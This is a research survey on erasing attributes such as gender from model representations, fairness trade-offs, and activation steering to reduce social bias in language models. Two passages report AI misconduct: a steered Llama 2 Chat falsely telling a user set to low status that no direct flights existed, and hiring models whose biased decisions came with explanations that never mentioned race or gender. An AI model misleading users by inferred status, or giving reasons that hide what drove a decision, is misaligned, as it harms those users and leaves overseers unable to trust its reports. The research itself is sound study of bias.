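He and colleagues (November 2026) identify a conflict that remains even if the erasure works exactly as intended. Let $W$ be a main-task label that is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, and let $Z$ be 1 for women and 0 for men. Take any linear score of the erased vectors and suppose that its average depends on the two labels as

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid W, Z] = aW + cZ$$

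up to a constant. The number $a$ is how much higher nurses score than others of the same gender, and $c$ is how much higher women score than men of the same profession. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of women who are nurses, $\pi_0$ the share of men who are, and $\beta = \pi_1 - \pi_0$. Women then average $a\pi_1 + c$ and men average $a\pi_0$, so the gap between them is

$$a\beta + c$$

Under linear guardedness, this gap is zero, so $c = -a\beta$. If the score depends on profession ($a \ne 0$) and profession is associated with gender ($\beta \ne 0$), women and men in the same profession must have different average scores.

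For example, suppose 60% of women and 20% of men are nurses, so $\beta = 0.4$, and nurses score 1 point higher. Women must then score 0.4 points lower than men in the same profession. If the original vectors had no such difference, the erasure creates it.

The score is then less accurate for some people than for others. A female nurse scores only $a(1-\beta) = 0.6$ points above a man who is not a nurse, while a male nurse scores $a(1+\beta) = 1.4$ points above a woman who is not one. With a positive association, the first kind of pair is more common, so overall accuracy usually falls.

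The formula assumes that being a nurse raises the score equally for women and men. Without that assumption, the gender difference within professions can take other forms, but He and colleagues prove that it can't vanish in both classes unless the classes have the same average score. Preserving the covariance with the main task doesn't help, so SPLINCE has the same problem. Perfect nonlinear erasure doesn't help either. If the vectors are fully independent of gender but still informative about a profession associated with gender, they must depend on gender within at least one class.

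Some leakage within classes can remain even when the attribute and the class are not associated, because LEACE deletes only one direction for a two-valued attribute. If female and male nurses differ along one direction, and women and men in other professions differ along another, at least one of these differences remains.

### Imputation and conditional leakage

What counts as a leak depends on what the recipient of the vectors may know. He and colleagues consider a hospital that shares vectors so that others can use them for one authorised task. Anyone who knows the task label $W$ can already make a guess about $Z$ from the association. They call this imputation. Its AUC is at most

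$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

or 0.70 in the example with the nurses. Conditional leakage is what the vectors reveal about $Z$ beyond that, among people with the same $W$. He and colleagues measure it by comparing only pairs who share a task label.

An attacker's AUC above the imputation ceiling proves conditional leakage, but a lower AUC is inconclusive because most of the pairs that an ordinary AUC compares may have different task labels. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE is even less informative, because its AUC is 0.5 by construction.

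Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), makes the groups' averages equal within each class. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the covariances between the vector and the attribute in the two classes, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of all the vectors. The edit is

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P_C\, \Sigma^{-1/2}\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

where $P_C$ projects onto the whitened directions $\Sigma^{-1/2}c_0$ and $\Sigma^{-1/2}c_1$. This is ordinary LEACE with a different target, and it deletes at most two directions. Fitting it requires examples with both labels, but applying it to new vectors requires neither.

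TC-LEACE sets $c$ to zero in the formula for the average score and leaves the overall gap at $a\beta$, so it deliberately gives up linear guardedness. It suits cases where recipients are allowed to know the task label and whatever follows from it. It is the wrong method if nobody should be able to guess the attribute at all.

### Chest tubes in X-rays

He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The authorised task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others, so $\beta$ was 0.77 and the imputation ceiling 0.886. The vectors came from RAD-DINO, a self-supervised model trained on chest X-rays. All figures are AUCs on new patients:

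| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vectors alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attack that used only the vectors scored below the ceiling, so a simple audit would have passed the vectors. But tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

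LEACE also did the damage that the formula predicts. The linear classifier's AUC for distinguishing pneumothorax patients with a tube from patients with neither pneumothorax nor a tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For pneumothorax patients without a tube, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the overall loss without leaking more to the strongest attacker, although it would have looked like the worse method judged by the first row alone.

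The conflict explains only a small part of the leakage, however. Some of the leakage arises because an eraser fitted on one set of patients works imperfectly on others. To rule this out, the researchers also fitted the erasers on the same vectors that would be released. After LEACE, a linear attacker given the diagnosis reached 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. After TC-LEACE, it reached about 0.50 and 0.48. A neural network still reached 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE across both diagnoses. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear information, which neither method targets.

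A third method increased the leakage. It uses each patient's true attribute to subtract their group's average difference from their vector. Part of that difference comes from the diagnosis, so patients with a tube lose some of the signal for pneumothorax and stand out from others with the same diagnosis. The neural network's AUC within diagnoses rose from 0.877 to 0.944 after the edit.

The medical evidence comes from one pair of labels, and each test set had only about 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax.

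### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To see whether the pattern is general, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, with one as the task and the other to hide, on vectors from four image models. The association between the two attributes in a pair ranged from zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones.

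After LEACE, the hidden attribute was still detectable among photographs with the same task label, with an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.90 depending on the model. This keeps more than 91% of the original margin above chance. The conflict between the two kinds of guardedness again explains little of this. For CLIP, a linear attacker who knew the task label reached an average AUC of only 0.579, and 0.619 among the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

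The theory was better at predicting how much a linear task classifier would lose. Using only measurements from before the erasure, it explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in the loss that comes from comparing people with different values of the attribute. A developer can therefore estimate this loss before choosing a method.

TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of that loss for the pairs with the strongest association, made almost no difference for the middle third of pairs, and was very slightly worse than LEACE for the weakest. After correction for multiple tests, the average improvement over all 85 pairs did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

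## Does hiding an attribute make classifiers' decisions fairer?

Most people who erase gender or race from a representation want fairer decisions, and erasure sometimes produces them. On frozen BERT vectors, INLP roughly halved the gap in true positive rate (TPR), and LEACE lowered it by about a fifth even after researchers refitted the profession classifier. But fairness has several definitions, and hiding an attribute guarantees only some of them.

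### What independence guarantees

A classifier satisfies demographic parity if it makes positive predictions equally often in each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1)$$

Equalized odds requires the rates to match among people with the same true outcome:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1$$

The TPR gap measures violations of the part with $y = 1$.

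Parikh and colleagues derive each criterion from a property of the representation. If the vector is fully independent of the attribute, any decision computed from the vector alone is too, so demographic parity holds. If the vector is independent of the attribute among people with the same outcome, equalized odds holds by the same argument. Both results assume that the classifier and its threshold don't receive the attribute from another source. Linear guardedness guarantees neither criterion, because a threshold can still select more people from one group when the group averages are equal.

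Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds when the outcome is more common in one group. Suppose a disease affects 40 of 100 people in group A and 10 of 100 in group B, and a classifier flags 25 people in each. Even if it chooses as well as possible, it misses 15 sick people in A and raises 15 false alarms in B, so it finds 62.5% of the sick people in A but all of those in B. With a yes-or-no outcome, both criteria can hold only if the predictions are statistically independent of the disease.

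Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To enlarge the difference in prevalence, they dropped half of the positive examples from the group that had the lower rate. These are five of the seven results, each for no removal, overall removal and removal within each outcome:

| Data | Gap in positive predictions | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.40, 0.04, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 |
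| Dutch census | 0.30, 0.01, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.07, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.21, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.15, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |

Overall removal nearly achieved demographic parity everywhere. It made the equalized-odds gap six times as large on the Dutch data, but reduced it on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. The theorem rules out meeting both criteria exactly, but a classifier can still move closer to both, especially if it starts far from them.

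On the Dutch data, overall removal also widened the gap between the groups in the share of positive predictions that were correct, from 0.27 to 0.63. Its guarantee holds only for the population it was fitted on. When the researchers fitted the removal on groups with equal prevalence and tested it on groups with very different prevalence, the gap in positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With removal within each outcome, the equalized-odds gap stayed at 0.05 or below.

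### Leakage and fairness in the same experiment

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, measured leakage and the TPR gap for eight ways of training a classifier. They used *Bias in Bios* and the DIAL tweets, for which dialect and sentiment were correlated in the training set and the test set was balanced. INLP, adversarial training and the researchers' own contrastive method are designed to hide the attribute. The contrastive method gives texts with the same main-task label similar vectors while mixing the groups together. FairBatch and a reweighting method change how much each group's examples count in training, without targeting leakage. Gate supplies the person's group to the classifier and balances the training data so that the classifier doesn't learn to use the group as a shortcut.

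The table shows the accuracy of a new nonlinear attacker and the root-mean-square TPR gap in percentage points:

| Method | Tweets: attacker | Tweets: gap | Biographies: attacker | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Three adversaries | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Contrastive, overall | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
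| Contrastive, within class | 80.1% | 15.9 | 84.9% | 14.8 |
| FairBatch | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Reweighting | 85.7% | 9.9 | 97.2% | 11.6 |
| Gate | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |

The overall contrastive method hid both attributes best, but on the biographies its gap was slightly larger than with no debiasing. Gate leaked both attributes completely and had one of the smallest gaps on both datasets, as well as the highest accuracy (76.2% and 83.7%).

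Shen and colleagues report that hiding the attribute correlates with fairness at 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies. They calculated these figures from thousands of artificial results, drawn from bell curves fitted to each method's five runs. Those results represent only eight methods, and a different selection could easily change the sign. The individual cases are more convincing. FairBatch and Gate show that a classifier can treat groups more equally without hiding anything, and the contrastive results show that hiding more doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. The adversaries did hide more of the attribute and narrow the gap, so the experiment doesn't show that removal is useless.

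*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, November 2026) compared newer erasure methods on BERT vectors from the same two sources. On the biographies, INLP lowered the gap from 16.2 points to 14.9, and LEACE lowered it to 14.5. On the tweets, the gap rose from 17.5 points to 17.9 with INLP and 18.6 with LEACE, increases small enough to be chance. The paper's own method, also called KINDER, lowered the gap to 15.2 on the biographies and 14.1 on the tweets. It expands each vector with random nonlinear features and then deletes the directions in which the groups' averages differ. The main comparison doesn't test the expansion alone, so some of the gain may come from giving the classifier richer features.

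Erasure can also narrow the gap for one attribute while widening it for another. On celebrity photographs, INLP reduced the gender gap from 6.6 to 3.4 points, but the age gap rose from 2.7 to 8.5 and accuracy fell from 91.1% to 85.7%.

### Superficial debiasing

A fair classifier may not stay fair if its vectors still encode gender. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, by Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, tests this by changing the classifier's last layer. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict professions from four versions of *Bias in Bios*: the original, a scrubbed version without names and gendered words, and two with equal numbers of women and men in each profession. They balanced one by dropping examples from the larger group (subsampling) and the other by repeating examples from the smaller group (oversampling).

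The team then measured how far a probe could compress the gender labels, and ran CEAT, a version of the WEAT association test for vectors that depend on context. Finally they froze each model and retrained only its classification layer, on the original biased data. The last two columns give the correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women:

| Training data | Gender compression | CEAT effect | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
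|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling seemed to be by far the best method, but most of the bias came back when the team retrained the last layer. They call this superficial debiasing. They also trained only a classifier on the subsampled data, leaving RoBERTa unchanged. The correlation was 0.15, so the classification layer alone can remove most of the measured bias. The risk is that bias may return when someone fits a new classifier to a "debiased" model.

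Compression partly predicted this. Differences in compression explained 5% of the variation in this correlation before retraining and 30% afterwards. CEAT explained less than 5% both times and did not distinguish the four models. On a second task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, compression explained 82% of the variation in the main bias measure before retraining and 71% afterwards, compared with 25% and 0.5% for CEAT.

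Orgad and colleagues therefore recommend compression as an indicator of gender bias. It is clearly the better of the two indicators, but still a rough guide. After retraining, the subsampled and scrubbed models were almost equally biased, although gender was about twice as compressible in one as in the other. Whether debiasing looks superficial also depends on the measure of bias. The team measured how far the true professions of people with the same predicted profession differ by gender. For the subsampled model, this difference stayed low after retraining, at 1.32 compared with 9.70 for the model trained on the original data.

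### Fairer predictions from more revealing vectors

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found cases where debiasing made the bias easier to extract. They studied dataset bias (accidental patterns in training data), not social bias. In one of their tasks, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. In the training data, it usually does when it reuses the first sentence's words, so models learn word overlap as a shortcut. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

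The debiasing methods first train a weak model that picks up little except the shortcut. One of them then trains the main model with the loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-p_{b,i})^{\gamma}\,\log p_{m,i}$$

where $p_{b,i}$ and $p_{m,i}$ are the probabilities that the weak and main models give to the correct answer for example $i$. If the shortcut already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, then at $\gamma = 2$ the example gets only 1% of its normal weight. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the shortcut doesn't solve.

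With ordinary fine-tuning, BERT got 38.9% of the HANS pairs with overlapping words right, and a linear probe for overlap reached a compression of 3.2. The best debiased model got 75.3% right, and compression rose to 4.8. Increasing $\gamma$ made overlap even easier to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov compared six to eight models for each of seven combinations of dataset and bias. In six of the seven, the bias was easier to extract from models that relied on it less, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76.

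The extra information about overlap makes sense if a model has to recognise overlap to discount it, and Mendelson and Belinkov say it isn't necessarily bad. Orgad and colleagues found no such uniform pattern for gender. Oversampling doubled compression, but scrubbing more than halved it, so the result for word overlap doesn't simply carry over to social attributes.

### Does bias carry over from the pretrained model?

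Researchers call a bias intrinsic if it lies in the pretrained model, and extrinsic if it appears in decisions on a particular task. If reducing intrinsic bias also reduced extrinsic bias, a developer could debias a model once for all its users.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) gave an early positive answer. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks with an added objective to reduce bias, replaced its classification layer, and fine-tuned it on a new task without that objective, and the lower bias carried over. But as Shen and colleagues note, Steed and others (2022) attributed bias in decisions more to the data for the final task than to the pretrained model.

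*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) tested three methods that debias BERT and the related model ALBERT before fine-tuning. One retrains the model on text with swapped gender words, one pushes the vectors of words like "doctor" and "nurse" to be at right angles to those of gendered words, and one, Sent-debias, projects out a gender subspace. None alone significantly reduced the TPR difference on *Bias in Bios*. Scrubbing or swapping gender words in the fine-tuning data helped more, and using swapped text in both stages helped most. Sent-debias did make predictions change less when the researchers swapped the gender words in a biography.

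The probe results may explain why the effect was so small. After Sent-debias, a linear classifier assigned stereotyped words to the expected gender with much less confidence, but in ALBERT it was right almost as often as before. A new classifier can amplify a weak signal if the signal still points to the expected gender. Two standard bias measures also gave conflicting results. On an association test, scores improved greatly with the second method and worsened with Sent-debias, while a test based on word predictions showed the reverse.

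Bias in the vectors also may not carry over to the output. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) defines bias as the distance between observed associations and a reference chosen in advance, such as the training data or an even split. By this measure, GPT-2's vectors exaggerated the biases of its training text, but the text it generated did not.

Most of this work fine-tuned models like BERT. People usually adapt newer language models by prompting them, which leaves the weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) studied Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. An occupation's bias is how much more often the model links it to "he" than to "she". Across 40 occupations, the bias in the models' next-word probabilities correlated at 0.94 or higher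 with the bias in their answers to prompts.

A high correlation is expected when the weights and the sentences are the same, and it does not measure the size of the bias. In the largest Llama model, average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a simple prompt, but the pattern across occupations stayed the same. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim.

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 to give "women" and "men" nearly equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan. In Llama, the difference between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. The researchers then used the models to predict income, employment and credit risk from short descriptions of people, either by fitting a classifier to each frozen model's vectors or by fine-tuning the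 model.

Fairness improved in 47 of 54 comparisons across three measures, and accuracy did not change significantly. Most gains were small; for example, the fine-tuned Llama's equalized-odds gap for income fell from 0.300 to 0.280. Some results on the small credit dataset got much worse, with the same model's gap rising from 0.130 to 0.240. This is the best evidence here that changing a recent language model can make later decisions somewhat fairer. It doesn't show that hiding gender does so, because the researchers balanced an association and did not test for leakage, and their printed example of a description states the person's sex. All three models date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters.

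### The case for keeping group information

A classifier sometimes needs information about a group to treat it fairly. Suppose a slang word expresses praise in 80% of tweets in one dialect and criticism in 80% of tweets in another, and nothing else in the tweet reveals the sentiment. A classifier that can recognise the dialect is right 80% of the time for both groups. One that can't has to interpret the word the same way in both dialects, so if it is right 80% of the time for one group, it is right only 20% of the time for the other. Gate's results on the tweets fit this argument, although balanced training may account for much of Gate's success.

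Parikh and colleagues make a similar case for medicine. Breast cancer is rare in men, so even a vector that contained only signs of the disease would reveal something about a patient's sex. Removing that information also removes some of the signs. It can also treat similar patients differently, because the method has to shift the two groups by different amounts to make their distributions match. Removing the information within each diagnosis causes a milder version of this problem. If sick patients in one group tend to be more severely ill, matching the groups gives the same vector to patients with different degrees of illness.

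One answer to the dialect argument is to erase dialect late in the network. The network can't interpret the slang word without the dialect, but after that step, the last vector can represent the sentiment without it. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to the tweets at that point. Erasing late doesn't help with disease, where the outcome itself differs between groups.

Another argument for removal, made by Mogharabin and colleagues, is that later users may apply the vectors to unknown tasks, where a fairness constraint designed for the first task may not hold. The superficial debiasing of the subsampled RoBERTa is an example. Parikh and colleagues accept part of the case for removal. All of their ordinary models encoded more about group membership than accurate prediction required, and in most of their tests, removal within each outcome reduced the equalized-odds gap while lowering AUC by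 at most 0.03. They recommend keeping only the group information needed for accurate and fair prediction, and some may be needed.

Which side has the better argument seems to depend largely on who controls the final classifier. A company that trains its own can balance the data, measure gaps between groups and correct them directly, as FairBatch does, whatever its vectors encode. A provider that only releases vectors can't do any of this, so it has the strongest reason to remove the attribute in advance. But removing it within each outcome requires outcome labels, which the provider doesn't have for tasks it can't foresee. It can only remove the attribute overall, which guarantees demographic parity if done perfectly, but not equal error rates.

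## Can probe directions reduce bias in large language models?

The erasure methods described so far edit one finished vector per text before a classifier uses it. A language model that writes text instead computes a new vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, and the vectors for later tokens depend on those for earlier ones. In steering, researchers edit these vectors while the model runs to change what it writes. They usually edit at a few chosen layers and repeat the edit for each new token.

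### Adding, deleting and reflecting a direction

Steering needs a direction $s$. It can be the weight vector of a trained probe, but more often it is the difference between the average vectors of two sets of texts, such as texts about women and texts about men. With $s$ scaled to length 1 and $h$ as the model's vector, the common edits are

$$h' = h + \alpha s, \qquad h' = h - \beta\,(s \cdot h)\,s, \qquad h' = h - (s \cdot h - m)\,s$$

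The first adds a fixed amount of the direction $s$. The second rescales the existing component along $s$. Setting $\beta = 1$ removes this component, a smaller $\beta$ weakens it, and $\beta = 2$ reverses its sign. The third, called affine editing, sets the component to a chosen value $m$.

In an invented example, women's vectors average 4 along $s$ and men's average 0:

| Edit | A vector that had 3 along $s$ | Women's and men's averages |
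|---|---|---|
| Add, $\alpha = -2$ | 1 | 2, −2 |
| Delete, $\beta = 1$ | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Reflect, $\beta = 2$ | −3 | −4, 0 |
| Set to the midpoint, $m = 2$ | 2 | 2, 2 |

Adding a vector moves both groups by the same amount, so a new probe at that layer would separate them as well as before. The shift can still change what the model writes, because later layers respond to it. Deletion and affine editing, by contrast, make the two groups' averages equal, which is the condition for linear guardedness.

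*MidSteer* proves that plain deletion is the same as LEACE if the vectors have a mean of zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The covariance matrix then drops out of LEACE's formula, which subtracts only $(s \cdot h)\,s$ from each vector $h$, where $s$ points along the difference between the groups' averages. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, and when they don't, plain deletion changes the vectors more than necessary.

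A different drawback of reflection is that it works in both directions. When the researchers used it to turn horses into motorcycles in an image generator, prompts for motorcycles began to produce horses. Their own method instead requires the edited vectors to covary with the source concept as the original vectors did with the target concept. With this method, prompts for motorcycles still produced motorcycles. The researchers also steered Llama 2 from toxicity towards helpfulness. At the highest strength, their method lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and barely affected unrelated topics. Plain steering left toxicity at 0.380 and cut the score for unrelated topics from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. None of these tests involved social groups.

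### Race and gender in simulated hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the most direct test on a social decision. They changed the names on real IT résumés to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, then asked language models whether to interview the person. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between versions of the same résumés. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder of discrimination law to a detailed framework for fair hiring.

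In this simple setting, the instructions kept the racial gap at about 2% or less in four open models. Then the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6% to 9%. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

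Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the bias, but deleting it made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not help detect the bias. They examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

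They then edited the open models' activations. To find the directions for race and gender, they averaged the activation vectors over all tokens for each group in a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios, then subtracted the averages. They divided each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. At every token and every layer, they set the activation's component along this direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gap usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%.

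The edit also worked on résumés that had no names but mentioned an alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit removed most of this difference, even though its directions were learned mainly from explicit signals such as names. This is good evidence that the directions generalise, although a college also signals things other than race.

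The cost to general ability depended on the model. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Deleting the directions had damaged the Gemma 3 models so severely that they could not give valid answers. This may be because their later layers normally receive values that are far from zero but not far from the midpoint.

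The results show that average decisions are fairer, but they don't show that the models no longer encode race. As printed, the edit does not make the groups' averages equal, because dividing by the standard deviations turns the direction away from the difference in averages. Suppose the groups' averages differ by 1 on each of two numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The edit then leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.4), about a third of the original distance, whereas LEACE would leave none.

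The bias measure, a difference in average interview rates, also does not count changes that cancel out, such as one résumé accepted only with a Black name and another only with a white one. The prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, so the experiment could not test whether the models chose the right people.

### What a chatbot infers about its user

A chatbot may also represent the person it is talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B to detect a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations labeled with these attributes were not available, so they generated 13,900 conversations in which language models played users with given attributes.

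Two sets of linear probes were trained on the vectors of different tokens. The "reading" probes used the last token of an appended sentence opening, such as "I think the gender of this user is". The "control" probes used the last token of the user's own message, where the model is about to answer a request. On held-out conversations, the reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate and the control probes 91% to 96%.

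To steer the model, the researchers added a probe's weight vector at layers 20 to 29. They asked 30 questions per attribute and generated two answers to each, with opposite settings such as high and low status. GPT-4 then judged which answer was which. It judged 117 of the 120 pairs correctly with the control probes and 105 with the reading probes, compared with about 60 expected from guessing. The control probes were therefore better at changing the answers, although they were slightly worse at detecting the attributes.

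Some effects were troubling. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed users the probes' predictions about them and let users change them, and 19 people tried it. After six turns of conversation, the predictions of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Three participants reported longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. But a man who kept getting suggestions for dresses would have welcomed stereotypical advice for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that for users like him, control over the model's assumptions may be better than removing them. Most participants were students or researchers,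 so other users might react differently.

A "gender" probe trained on the synthetic conversations may partly detect stereotypes, because a language model playing a female user may talk about stereotypically female interests. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separated stated identity from stereotypes. They built 14,000 conversations from templates in which the user either stated a demographic group or did not, and then asked about neutral or stereotypical foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. They trained their probes only on the introductions, with an extra class for "no information".

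Stereotypes alone had a large effect on the models' vectors. After six rounds about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. When users asked the models to identify the user's race or gender, the answers almost never revealed the stereotype, so asking a model directly is a poor test of what it assumes.

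The effect sometimes persisted even when users had stated their group. In Llama, stereotypes about another gender led the probe to predict the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Neplenbroek and colleagues countered this by adding the probe's weights for the stated group. The models then rated the stated group as most probable at the end of the conversation in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. Part of this success comes from the test using the same appended sentence as the probe's training. But the models also mentioned the stated group more often in ordinary answers. With too much steering, an answer consisted only of the group's name.

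Steering towards "no information" worked much less well. Answers to indirect questions, such as requests for a story about the user's culture, mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than without steering. This is a serious limitation because most users do not state their race or age. One possible reason for the result is that adding a vector does not remove the stereotype's effect on the model's representation. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not try projection, a more natural way to make a model ignore an attribute.

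### Fewer stereotypes, or fewer answers?

Other researchers look for a direction for bias rather than for a social group. Dubey (2025), in *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation*, wrote 70 stereotyped and 70 neutral sentences and trained logistic-regression probes on GPT-2 Large to tell them apart. From layer 16 on, the probes did so almost perfectly. But the stereotyped sentences generalise about groups ("Women are too emotional to be CEOs"), while a neutral one may only mention an engineer solving a problem, so a probe could succeed by detecting any generalisation about a group.

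The steering vector was the neutral average minus the stereotyped average. Dubey calls the mitigation successful based on three completions, one of which still has women letting men go first. This is too little evidence to show that steering reduced bias, even in this 2019 model.

Larger tests use BBQ, a collection of about 58,000 multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In half of them, the text does not contain the answer, and the correct choice is some version of "can't answer". For example, the text may describe two people in a car stopped by the police, and the question is who was driving. The other half include the missing information.

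*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) computed steering vectors for eight kinds of bias in Mistral 7B, using 300 pairs of BBQ prompts for each. The prompts in a pair differed only in the answer letter, and one answer was less stereotypical than the other. The steering vector was the direction along which the pairs' differences were largest. The researchers added it at layer 13 or 14 and tuned its strength on separate questions. Steering raised accuracy on BBQ by 12.8% on average, compared with 8.9% for a prompt asking for fair answers and 6.2% for fine-tuning on the same data. On StereoSet, which measures the probability a model assigns to stereotyped sentences, steering gained only 1% and fine-tuning did better.

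Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, automated the choice of examples. Their best method for bias collects the questions a model gets wrong, then subtracts the average vector for its wrong answers from the average for the correct ones. Across ten BBQ categories and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 10.1%. Steering alone was not consistently better than showing the model ten worked examples in the prompt, but using both added about 3% to the effect of the examples.

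A vector can raise a model's accuracy on BBQ without reducing its bias, by making it decline more often, because "can't answer" is correct for half of the questions. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) calls such effects answerability confounds. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found directions of this kind in an experiment on factual questions, reported in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. When they steered three models towards "unknown", the models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more of the questions on which they had been wrong and inconsistent. BBQ can reveal this effect, because declining is wrong in the half that does contain the answers, but only if researchers report the two halves separately.

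Measuring how a model continues a text avoids the problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests whether models continue African-American English text in the same dialect or switch to standard English. In six models, steering lowered a probability-based measure of the bias by 7% to 21%. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, lowered it by 3% to 10%, and prompting did worse than steering on every measure. But much of the bias remained after steering, as the models picked the continuation in African-American English only 50% to 66% of the time.

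### Steering without labels

All these directions depend on labelled or contrasting examples. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (2025) instead extracts a gender direction by weighting prompts by the model's output probabilities. Another approach learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from a model's activations and labels each one afterwards by the texts in which it is active.

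Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or political ideology. The researchers added each one at strengths from −20 to 20. Scores on general knowledge changed little between −5 and 5 but fell sharply beyond that range.

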